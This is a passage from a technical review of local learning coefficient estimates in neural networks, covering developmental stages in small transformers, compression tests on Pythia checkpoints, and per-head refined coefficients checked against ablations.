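The replication also varied input sparsity, the proportion of features that are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps only two features, so superposition does not form. Yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much over training as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, where superposition does form. The author concludes that drift in the estimate does not track the formation of circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation.

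This result comes from one author's forum post, and the comparison is imperfect. Denser inputs change the size of the loss, which at practical sampler settings can change the estimate even when degeneracy stays the same. Learning to store two features would also be expected to change the estimate. The result is still a useful warning against inferring from a rising estimate in a language model that a specific structure has formed. The toy model allows a comparison with runs that lack the structure, and the estimate moved more in those runs.

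### A regression transformer trained on fresh data

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer on regression problems, and their setup is a better test of whether jumps need repeated data. Each context contains eight input–output pairs that follow one hidden rule. The rule is a list of four random numbers, and the input is another list of four. The output is the sum of the products of matching numbers, plus noise. The transformer has about 52,000 parameters and has to predict each output from the pairs before it.

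Each of the 500,000 training steps used 256 new contexts, each with its own rule. The network was therefore trained on 128 million contexts once each, close to the number in Pythia's training. The task was simple enough, and the run long enough, that the loss changed little over the last three quarters of training. Data reuse and nearness to a minimum occur together in a grokking experiment, but this network got close to a minimum without reuse, so reuse can't explain any stages that appear.

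Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into five stages:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the network learned or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Always predicts about zero, the best answer that ignores the context |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Infers the rule from earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights go to zero |
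| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse of weights spreads to earlier layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Until step 40,000, the loss falls and the learning-coefficient estimate rises, as in the superposition model. The network moves from a crude solution to a better one that uses more of its parameters. Five runs with different seeds went through the same five stages with very little variation, so these stages are much more reproducible than the jumps in the superposition model.

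Single-pass training produced the kind of change that the Bayesian account predicts, but hundreds of times later than that account predicts at equilibrium. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, the estimated learning coefficient rose by 149 and the loss fell by 2.21, a ratio of about 67. If we treat the estimates as true coefficients, this ratio gives a critical sample size of about 400 contexts, which the network had seen by its second step. The network began this stage after 256,000 contexts and finished it after 10 million. The loss here is a squared error averaged over positions, and converting it to nats per context would make the predicted sample size even smaller.

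From step 40,000 to step 320,000 the loss and the estimated LLC both fell, which contradicts the claim that the LLC rises whenever the network improves. A solution with lower loss and a lower LLC should have had more posterior weight than the earlier one at every sample size, unless the bounded terms strongly favored the earlier one. A Bayesian learner would have had no reason to spend time at the more complex solution first. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of network development do not account for these stages.

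Hoogland and colleagues propose a possible mechanism for the fall in the LLC. Normalization layers rescale the activity inside the network, with one weight per dimension. When one of these weights goes to zero, the parameters that read from that dimension have less effect on the output, or none if the matching bias also vanishes. This adds free directions in parameter space, which should lower the LLC. The weights collapsed without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. But the argument holds only if the weights are exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how much of the fall it explains.

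Away from a minimum, the slope of the loss makes the estimate too low. This error shrinks as training flattens the slope, which raises the estimate, so it is unlikely to explain the fall. The earlier rise of 149 is harder to interpret, because the loss was falling steeply when that stage began and the shrinking error may account for part of the rise.

### Marking stages by plateaus

The stage boundaries in the regression run come from the LLC estimates. If learning moves in jumps, the LLC should be steady between jumps. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger networks to be more gradual but still separated by brief plateaus, so they look for these plateaus and call the period between two of them a stage.

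The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, using a Gaussian process.
2. Calculate the slope of this curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the estimates change more slowly as training goes on.
3. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or wherever its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and the use of the step's logarithm instead of the step itself. Once these are fixed, finding it requires no further human judgment.

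Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. The slope at a peak or trough is zero whether it is measured against the step or the logarithm of the step. The regression run has a peak at step 40,000 and a trough at step 320,000, so those two boundaries are fairly robust. At the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 126,000, the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction. Whether this flattening counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance, and its position can shift with the time scale.

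The method would also divide up any smooth curve that wobbles, so a boundary alone is not evidence that the solution changed. That evidence has to come from independent measurements, such as the network's errors on unusual inputs or the size of its normalization weights. In the regression run, these measurements changed roughly where the estimates indicated. Two of the boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, were also clearly visible in the loss, so the estimate was more useful later in the run, where the loss was almost flat.

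Hoogland and colleagues also calculated the sum of the loss's curvatures and the largest single curvature, which take less compute than the LLC estimate, but these showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature was falling while the LLC estimate was still rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose while the estimate fell. The comparison favors the LLC estimate, but it assumes that the boundaries are in the right places, and the researchers used that estimate to define them.

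### A general solution that gives way to memorization

In the regression run, every context had a new rule. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on fixed lists of 1 to 32,768 rules, and one on an unlimited supply of rules. Each rule now had eight numbers, and each context had 16 pairs. Every network trained on 153.6 million contexts.

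A network can solve this task in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the rule from the pairs in the context, which works equally well for rules outside the list. It can also memorize the list and weight each rule by how well it fits the pairs. For any finite list, memorization gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows.

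With up to 128 rules, the networks ended up close to the memorizing solution, and with 362 or more they ended up close to ridge regression. Networks trained on between 16 and 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Ridge regression is less accurate but simpler, so the theory predicts it only while n is small.

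Their LLC estimates for the fully trained networks partly support this. The estimate for memorizing networks rose with the number of rules, and it passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the list size where the temporary solution began to appear. Above 32 rules it unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because those networks had only partly memorized the list. Estimates taken during training were less clear. In some runs the estimate spiked around when the network began to leave ridge regression. In runs with longer lists the spike was weak or missing, and a general decline late in training, like the one in the smaller regression transformer, may have hidden it.

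Carroll and colleagues' experiment is relevant to single-pass training because each training context was a fresh sample. With 128 rules, though, each rule appeared in about 1.2 million contexts. Memorizing the rules lowers the population loss because the population contains only those rules, so fresh data does not remove the advantage of memorizing, unlike in grokking. A single-pass network can thus lower its loss by memorizing whatever its data source keeps repeating, even if no example appears twice.

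As the theory predicts, networks with longer lists of rules left ridge regression later. Loss on new rules was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules and at step 14,700 with 128. Carroll and colleagues used the theory only for such qualitative predictions. Step 14,700 corresponds to about 15 million contexts, and the critical-size equation gives that number only if the loss difference is about a millionth of the LLC difference.

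Networks trained on 362 rules or more stayed with ridge regression until training stopped, contrary to one qualitative prediction. Memorization has the lower loss for every finite list, so a Bayesian learner with enough data should always switch to it eventually. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons for this failure to switch. The networks may be too small to memorize so many rules, and smaller architectures did switch behavior at slightly shorter lists. Training may have been too short, although near the threshold the networks' loss on new rules reached its minimum long before the end. Or the networks may have lost the ability to change, since the threshold roughly coincides with the late decline in LLC estimates, when many weights may already have collapsed. The researchers could not decide between these explanations or rule out that SGD follows a different principle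 from the posterior.

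## Coefficients of whole language models trained in one pass

The regression transformer went through stages even though every training context was new. However, it solved an artificial task and came close to a minimum. Language models trained in one pass are a harder test, because their loss is still falling when training stops. Researchers have estimated the LLC of such models at sizes from 3 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest models go through stages, while in most of the larger ones the estimated LLC rises smoothly.

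### Ten runs of one small model

Lau and colleagues tested whether the estimator gives consistent results on a language model. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on text from the Pile, a large public collection. Each run took 50,000 steps of 100 contexts and covered about 5 billion tokens in a single epoch. The model has 3,355,016 parameters, but 84% of them convert tokens and positions into vectors or vectors back into tokens, which leaves about half a million for the attention heads.

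They repeated the run with ten random seeds and estimated the LLC once at the end of each. All ten estimates were a tiny fraction of the parameter count, and they were very similar, so neither the random start nor the sampler's own randomness dominates the result. The estimates could still be wrong, because a sampler with a constant bias would also return similar values each time, and nobody knows this model's true coefficient. In such cases, Lau and colleagues rely on relative values, comparing models that differ in a single respect.

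### Five stages in text read once

Hoogland and colleagues trained the same architecture with the same recipe, used the same sampler settings, and tracked the estimate throughout training. The training text came from the first 10 million lines of a filtered version of the Pile. Training ended before using all of them, and no line was repeated, although two lines could contain the same passage. The sampler used a separate million lines.

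The run was also far from convergence. The learning rate stayed constant throughout, and the loss fell by another 0.34 nats over the last 33,000 steps. The stages in this run therefore can't depend on repeated passes over the data or on being near a minimum.

The plateau method divided the run into five stages:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Implied change in sampled loss | What the model learned |
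|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 | Common longer sequences; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.25 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | 0.00 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.26 | No significant change found |

Independent measurements support the first four rows. At step 900, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for guessing the next token from the current one alone. After that, removing the position information began to worsen its predictions, and the model got much better at finishing common sequences of three or four tokens. From step 6,500, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the preceding token. From step 8,500, two heads in the second layer learned to look back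 to an earlier occurrence of the current token, completing the circuit for continuing repeated phrases. The model's predictions late in a context then improved relative to those early in it.

The stages overlap. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began reading from and writing to shared dimensions before step 6,500, when neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs had measurably changed.

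Hoogland and colleagues found no new structure in the last stage. The learning-coefficient estimates are noisy late in training, so the researchers drew no conclusions from smaller fluctuations. All five models they trained, each with a different seed, went through the first four stages, and in three of them the procedure split the final stage further. The stage boundaries are less obvious in the loss than they were for the regression transformer, so here the estimates gave information that a glance at the loss curve would not.

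Like the two-layer model, a one-layer model with 3.1 million parameters finished learning which token follows which at about step 900, when it also began to use position. But its LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, while the two-layer model's rose. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate the drop. Evidently, the estimate can rise in one architecture and fall in another during similar learning, so the direction of the change does not identify what the model has learned.

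### What moved the estimate

With nβ at 21.7, the published estimates and checkpoint losses are enough to calculate how the average loss of the sampled networks changed. The fourth column of the table gives the result, which is approximate because the two losses come from different held-out text.

While the induction heads formed, the checkpoint's loss fell by 0.40 nats, but the sampled loss, measured on perturbed networks around the checkpoint, stayed the same. The estimate rose by 8.62, almost exactly 21.7 times the checkpoint's improvement. The sampler's perturbations are large at these settings, and any ability they destroy would raise the estimate by the same 21.7 for each nat it takes off the checkpoint's loss, regardless of the geometry closer to the checkpoint. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that the circuit tightly constrains the parameters.

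The estimate still reflects more than the loss. It rose by 58 in total, whereas it would have risen by 97 if the sampled loss had stayed constant throughout training. The drop between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is the most informative part of the curve, because the checkpoint improved while the estimate fell, so the perturbed networks must have improved even more. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but leave this open.

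The trade-off between fit and complexity cannot explain the timing of the induction stage. A gain of 0.40 nats per token adds up to about 409 nats over a context of 1,024 tokens. An LLC cannot exceed half the number of parameters, which is 1.68 million here. Even if the two solutions' LLCs differed by that much, the critical sample size would be about 44,000 contexts, which the model had processed by step 440. A Bayesian learner would therefore have adopted induction heads long before the stage began at step 8,500. The 44,000-context bound ignores the free energy formula's bounded terms, but it does not rely on any LLC estimate.

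### Predicting how well a model compresses

For larger models, the main evidence comes from Urdshals and colleagues, who asked whether Pythia checkpoints with higher LLC estimates are harder to compress. The models they studied have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and all trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, which is close to one pass over the Pile.

Their theory begins with a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender transmits a dataset in two parts, first a description of one setting of the network and then the data, encoded with that network's predictions. They can agree on a finite list of candidate distributions and give shorter names to those that occupy more of the parameter space. A longer, finer list contains a better match for the data, but its entries need longer names. The best compromise has a tolerance of about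 1/n. The message is then longer than the ideal one by

λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + terms that stay bounded

This is the complexity penalty from the free energy formula, now measured as message length.

A less formal argument connects the penalty to quantization, which means storing each weight with limited precision. Suppose a computer rounds every weight to a grid with spacing h. One grid cell has volume h^d, where d is the number of parameters. If that volume must be no larger than the volume V(ε) of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then the number of bits needed per parameter is about

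b = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A higher LLC means a smaller low-loss region, and so a finer grid. Comparing the volume of a grid cell with that of the region is a shortcut, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. The cell has to fit inside the region, and a cube can stick out of a long, thin region even when the region's volume is much larger.

To test the prediction, they rounded all the weights of a checkpoint to evenly spaced values that divide the range from −m to m into equal intervals. For each number of intervals, they chose the m that gave the lowest loss. They then found the smallest number of intervals at which rounding raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend there, and other tolerances gave similar results. A rise of 0.5 nats is sizeable, since it multiplies the probability of the correct token by 0.61 on geometric average.

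The critical number of intervals rose with the LLC estimate, almost linearly over a large range of checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98 for the fitted models). Urdshals and colleagues regard this as an independent check that the estimates capture something meaningful about models of this size.

### How much the fits show

An R² of 0.98 would be easy to obtain here because the LLC estimate and the critical number of intervals both rise with the training step. Almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would fit well, including the training step itself. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the critical number against the training step, the curves looked much the same as those against the LLC. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported in 2024, without reference to the LLC, that low-bit quantization favors undertrained models.

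The choice of checkpoints also helps the fits. The study covers steps 2,000 to 90,000, and each fitted line uses only part of that range. Urdshals and colleagues left out the last 37% of training, after step 90,000, because the original runs appeared unstable. The models should be nearest to a minimum in that period, and the theory should apply best there. The study also omits step 90,000 for the 14-million and 70-million-parameter models because the quantization procedure failed there.

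The test also doesn't closely match the formula, which predicts that the number of bits (the logarithm of the number of intervals) grows linearly with the LLC. The fits use the number of intervals itself, which would grow exponentially if the formula held. Over a short range, though, exponential growth is hard to tell from linear growth.

The predicted size of the effect is wrong by a much larger margin. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per parameter. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with λ estimated at 500, that is about 0.00000007 bits. A better estimate of λ would not fix this, because λ is at most d/2 and the prediction is therefore at most half a bit. Even the coarsest usable grid, which has three values, needs more than one bit per parameter. The formula omits the constant that multiplies the power of ε in the volume law, and at such a loose tolerance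 that constant matters more than the exponent.

Curvature contributes to that constant and might explain the correlation by itself. Rounding shifts each weight by up to h/2. If the errors are independent and the loss is quadratic, the average rise in loss is h²/24 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The number of intervals needed at a fixed tolerance then grows with the square root of this sum. At the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the LLC estimate is roughly proportional to the same sum if most curvatures are well below 10, apart from the effect of any slope. Both measurements would then rise with curvature even if degeneracy stayed the same. A rise of 0.5 nats may be too large for the quadratic approximation, so this explanation should be tested by comparing how well the LLC estimate and the sum of curvatures predict the critical number.

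Other ways of damaging the weights gave less uniform results:

| Method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the limit m set to the largest weight | Less compressible as the estimate rises, but with worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly less compressible as the estimate rises; flat late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less tolerance as the estimate rises |
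| Noise of the same size for every weight | More complicated |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Curves too irregular for a comparison |

Noise of the same size for every weight is the closest of these to the localized posterior, whose Gaussian penalty treats all weights alike, so one might have expected it to show the clearest relation. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the weights' magnitudes during training complicated the result.

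The study shows that the estimates vary systematically with a practical property of the model, measured by a different procedure, so they are not just noise. Showing that the estimates contain information about compressibility beyond what the stage of training already gives would require comparing checkpoints with the same loss and the same number of steps.

### The case for fixed settings

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses of LLC estimation. The convergence theorems for the sampler require technical conditions that do not hold for all neural networks. The inverse temperature affects the estimates in ways that nobody fully understands, and the theoretically recommended value did not give stable results for these models. The estimates are also unrealistic in size, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters.

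They also call the assumption of independent data a severe weakness for language, though they find it reasonable for pretraining loss if each full context counts as one example. The framework doesn't yet cover gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or a base model's task performance.

Urdshals and colleagues respond by comparing checkpoints of a single model at fixed sampler settings. They hypothesize that the settings affect the estimate equally at every checkpoint. Models of different sizes can't be compared this way because the researchers reduced the step size from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest and ran shorter chains on models with a billion parameters or more.

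The hypothesis is doubtful even within one model. If the weights grow, the same Gaussian penalty allows a smaller change relative to their size, so the effect of fixed settings changes. The results for equal-sized noise suggest that this matters in Pythia. The slope of the loss also changes during training, which changes the error it causes in the estimate.

The estimates are also large enough to raise concerns about the sampler. Dividing an estimate by nβ = 30 gives the rise in loss, which is 3.3 nats for an estimate of 100 and 10 nats for an estimate of 300. If a sampler reduced a checkpoint with a loss of 2.5 to uniform guessing, which has a loss of 10.8, the estimate would be about 250 whatever the number of parameters. One would therefore expect such a sampler to give estimates in the hundreds at every model size. The sampler in this study was preconditioned and may have behaved much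 better than that, which could be checked from the sampled losses but not from the estimates alone.

### Smooth growth and missing stages

In the Pythia models with 160 million parameters or more, the LLC estimate rises smoothly with the training step. The curves for the models with 14 to 70 million parameters are less regular. The irregularities may be stages that disappear in larger models, but they may also have other causes. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that unstable training caused one very large estimate for the 14-million-parameter model.

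The curves may be smooth because larger models learn many things at overlapping times. Suppose a model acquires 100 abilities, with starting times spread evenly over 90,000 steps, and each adds 3 to the estimate over 5,000 steps. About five or six are forming at any moment, and the total rises by roughly 3.3 every 1,000 steps with no visible plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large-scale changes to stand out. They also suggest that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because each pair of tokens is rarer with a larger vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

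This explanation is plausible but hard to test with whole-model estimates, which would look the same if the model learned everything gradually. Other measurements suggest that broad phases remain visible in larger models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the effective rank of a model's internal representations drops sharply early in pretraining, recovers, and later declines. Overlap has not smoothed out these changes, so either they have little effect on the LLC estimate or the important ones happen before the compression study's first checkpoint.

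The spacing of the checkpoints makes an early miss likely. Hoogland and colleagues saved their small model every 10 steps and mostly used every tenth checkpoint. The Pythia release, as *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* describes it, has checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512 and then only every 1,000 steps. Each Pythia step also processes about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as a step of the small model. If the stages happened after the same number of tokens in both, they would end at these points in Pythia's training:

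| End of stage in the small model (step) | Tokens processed | Equivalent Pythia step |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 92 million | 44 |
| 6,500 | 670 million | 317 |
| 8,500 | 870 million | 415 |
| 17,000 | 1.7 billion | 830 |
| 50,000 | 5.1 billion | 2,441 |

If the larger model went through the same stages at the same token counts, the stage in which the estimate fell would lie entirely between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. The induction heads would be complete before step 1,000, while the compression study begins at step 2,000. But a larger model may not learn at the same token counts, and models usually learn less per token with larger batches. If the stages instead occurred at the same step counts, several would fall inside the range studied. The true correspondence is probably somewhere between matching by tokens and matching by steps.

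Coarse checkpoints hide short plateaus and temporary dips, but a lasting jump would still appear as a large difference between neighboring checkpoints. If Pythia underwent an isolated change later in training that was large enough to affect the whole-model estimate, the curve should be noticeably steeper there.

Computing time is one reason for using few checkpoints. A single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, so all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 hours. For the two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 GPU hours on the estimates and 6 on training.

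Sampler bias would undermine the Pythia curves more than any other explanation. If perturbed networks have about the same poor loss at every checkpoint, the estimate rises by 30 for every nat by which the checkpoint improves, and the curve is as smooth as the loss curve. The concern is realistic because the standard sampler that Ji and colleagues ran on Pythia-1B moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. But the compression study used a different sampler, settings and task, so Ji and colleagues' result does not show that the study's estimates merely mirror the loss. In the small model, the sampled loss changed during training and the estimate once fell together with the checkpoint's loss, so that model's estimates did not merely mirror the loss.

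Anyone with the full results could check this. Suppose the estimate rises by 100 between two Pythia checkpoints while the loss falls by 0.5 nats. The fall in loss accounts for only 15 of the 100. The other 85 would require the sampled loss to rise by 2.8 nats, which would mean that the later checkpoint is more sensitive to the sampler's perturbations.

Greater sensitivity could still simply result from the learning-rate schedule. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied mainly models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, measuring the largest curvatures and plotting the loss along a random direction. Very early in training, the models moved from sharp regions of the loss landscape to flatter ones. After that, the shape of the landscape around them depended largely on gradient noise. Models trained with batches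 of 0.49 million tokens ended up in wider basins than those trained with batches of 7.8 million.

In Zhou and colleagues' theory, the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and less noise leads to deeper but sharper basins. Pythia's learning rate declines over most of training, so under this theory its basin would gradually narrow. The same perturbation would then increase the loss more, which would raise the LLC estimate without any new structure. The small model fits this account, since its learning rate was constant and its estimate rose by only 1.77 over the last two thirds of training. But it is also much smaller and may simply have run out of things to learn, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training one model with a constant learning rate and another with a declining one would separate the two explanations.

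The early flattening also contrasts with the small model's LLC estimate, which rises by 26.4 over the first 900 steps. The two results are compatible because the LLC does not measure curvature and the models differ. The steep slope of the loss early in training may also exaggerate the rise.

These explanations are compatible. The checkpoint spacing probably explains why the earliest stages are missing, while overlap, the learning rate and sampler bias could each smooth the rest of the curve.

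### Larger and newer models

The compression study still appears to be the largest to follow whole-model LLC estimates through pretraining. In their November 2026 survey of related work, Ji and colleagues list it alongside a study of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. The reward-model study can show that the estimator runs at that size, but it provides little evidence about training in a single pass over text.

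Suitable models with public checkpoints exist. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which skills emerge in OLMo-2 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and in the newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. It samples about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens. The small model's entire training run is about a quarter of that interval, so looking for its stages in a larger model would require many more checkpoints from the first few billion tokens.

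## Coefficients of single components and the circuits they belong to

A learning coefficient estimated for a whole language model reflects everything the model is learning, so it can hide a change in one small part. Researchers have therefore estimated coefficients for single components, such as attention heads, hoping to see when each one takes on its role. In a small language model, heads with the same role have similar learning-coefficient curves over training. In Pythia-1B, however, much of the signal is ordinary curvature, and much of its change over training is a trend that all the components share.

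### Restricting the coefficient to some weights or some data

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) restricts the LLC in two ways. In weight refinement, the sampler applies its updates and noise to only one component's weights and holds the rest of the network at its checkpoint values. Data refinement calculates the loss on a different distribution from the training data, such as computer code. The two can be combined.

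The refined LLC has the same volume-law definition as the ordinary one, except that V(ε) covers only nearby settings of the component's weights and the loss is computed on the chosen data.

The coefficients of the components do not add up to the coefficient of the model. With the loss (u + v)², each parameter has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed, and the pair together also has 1/2. A pair's coefficient can also be larger than the sum. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs a + b − ab, with both parameters at 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Each parameter has a coefficient of zero when the other is fixed, while the pair has 1/2. Two components that can stand in for each other may therefore both look unimportant when measured separately.

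The definition also requires the checkpoint to be a minimum of the chosen loss with respect to the chosen weights. Weight refinement makes this easier to satisfy, because only the slope along the component's own weights matters. Data refinement makes it harder, because a model that has fully converged on a general text collection may not be at a minimum of the loss on code, and the remaining slope can distort the estimate.

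### Attention heads in a small language model

Wang and colleagues studied the two-layer attention-only model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. The model has eight heads in each layer. Wang and colleagues used the same sampler settings at every checkpoint, nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

They sorted the 16 heads by role at the end of training:

| Role | Heads | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
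| Previous-token | 2 in the first layer | Attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 in the first layer | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 2 in the second layer | Continue phrases that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 in the first layer, 6 in the second | Help to complete common sequences, usually of three or four tokens and sometimes with gaps |

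The heads' estimates followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the heads' roles. The groups were most distinct in the second layer, where every algorithm they tried separated the two induction heads from the rest. In the first layer, the algorithms differed in which head they split off next.

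To check the roles without using the LLC, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation). From a large sample, they then found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program sorted these tokens by pattern, such as a repeated phrase, a closing bracket or a common sequence, and the researchers also inspected them by hand. For one second-layer head, 98% of the affected tokens closed a bracket, a quotation mark or a similar pair.

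The match between curves and roles is good evidence that the estimates reflect something about what heads do. But each layer has only eight curves, sorted into a few groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. Standard measures of clustering quality were not useful with so few curves. In addition, "multigram" is the label for every head that has none of the other roles.

Three more training runs with different seeds gave similar curves, and the groups from the first run mostly applied to them too. In some of these runs the whole-model estimate never fell, although it had fallen during a stage of Hoogland and colleagues' main run. But the multigram heads' estimates began to fall at about the same point in every run. At least in this model, the component estimates were more reproducible than the fall in the whole-model estimate.

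### Predictions that interventions confirmed

Wang and colleagues also used refined estimates to make predictions that they could test in other ways. The two induction heads had almost the same estimate on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher estimate on code, which suggested that it specialized in patterns common in code. Ablating that head did the most damage to repeated phrases containing punctuation and special characters, while ablating the other affected more ordinary repetitions.

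On code, the two heads' estimates also peaked several thousand steps apart. The researchers compared the timing of these peaks with how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a context than the 50th, which measures how well it uses earlier text. With one induction head ablated, most of any remaining improvement should come from the other. In each case, the improvement appeared when the remaining head's estimate peaked. This is the most direct evidence that a component's estimate can indicate when its role formed.

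Another prediction was about how the layers work together. Wang and colleagues used a one-layer model's predictions as the data, so the estimates reflected only patterns simple enough for that model to learn. From about step 6,500, these estimates fell for the first-layer multigram heads. This suggested that the heads were handling fewer simple sequences and supporting second-layer heads instead. At step 8,500, for example, a first-layer head helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head did this instead.

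By the end of training, disrupting only the information that first-layer multigram heads send to the bracket-matching head made predictions worse for nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. The effect on nested brackets appeared when the learning-coefficient estimates had suggested it would.

These conclusions depend on the probe responding to the same kind of change in the same way at different checkpoints, not on the model being near a minimum. The ablations provide an independent check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are probably not minima and that nobody knows the true coefficients, but they expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly even if the values are wrong.

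The measurement may not have to be an LLC estimate. Wang and colleagues also computed the sum of the loss's curvatures for each head. This sum partly separated the roles, but its curves were noisier, and one induction head looked much like a multigram head. At the end of training, though, both the sum and resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC estimate did. The LLC estimate's advantage was mainly in the shape of its curves over time.

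### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues tested the same idea against a circuit they had identified without using geometry. They used the nested-bracket task, which has a known solution. A program can add each opening bracket to a stack, remove the top one at each closing bracket, and then close whichever is on top.

Pythia-1B has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The researchers measured a component's importance by zero-ablation, setting its output weights to zero so that it contributed nothing to later layers, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The change can be large even if the component normally makes the model worse at the task, and small even if the component helps, as when another component can do the same job.

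They first ablated components one at a time, and then restored components to a heavily ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. With further tests of what each component reads and writes, this gave a circuit of 26 components in five stages:

1. The first layer's eight heads and MLP encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next layers update the stack.
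3. Five later heads find which type of bracket needs closing.
4. One MLP translates that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

Removing the directions in which the second-stage components represent the stack reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore uses its representation of the stack, which is much stronger evidence for the circuit than being able to read the stack from the model's internal state.

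### Curvature and causal effect

Ji and colleagues then compared each component's geometry with its ablation effect at all 154 checkpoints. They measured the curvatures directly with their divergence-based loss, so the results do not depend on convergence.

Their main measure was the Fisher trace, the sum of these curvatures over all of a component's weights (multiplied by 1/2, which doesn't affect the comparisons). For each component, they tested whether the trace and the ablation effect changed together from one checkpoint to the next. They used partial rank correlations, which compare the order of the changes after accounting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, and 0 means no relation.

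The median correlation across the 144 components was 0.51, and 97% of the components had a positive correlation. Comparing changes is a stricter test than comparing levels, because the levels of two quantities can easily correlate just because both drift in the same direction during training. The levels had a correlation of 0.59 before the adjustments and only 0.15 after them.

But most of the relation was not specific to the component. When Ji and colleagues replaced a component's own ablation history with the median history of all components, the result was 0.50, almost the same. With the history of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. In 82% of cases, a component's trace matched its own history better than it typically matched another component's, so some of the signal was specific. Still, a rise in a component's trace mainly indicated that components throughout the model were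 becoming more important.

A component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. Where the trace changed by more than 5%, they attributed 44% of the change to the weights that process the component's output, 35% to the earlier layers that supply its input, and 21% to its own weights. The late rise in the trace came almost entirely from changes in the input, and changes to the components' own weights would have lowered it.

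This means that a component's curvature can change at a different time from the component itself. The trace can still be a valid measure of the component's importance, because importance also depends on the rest of the network.

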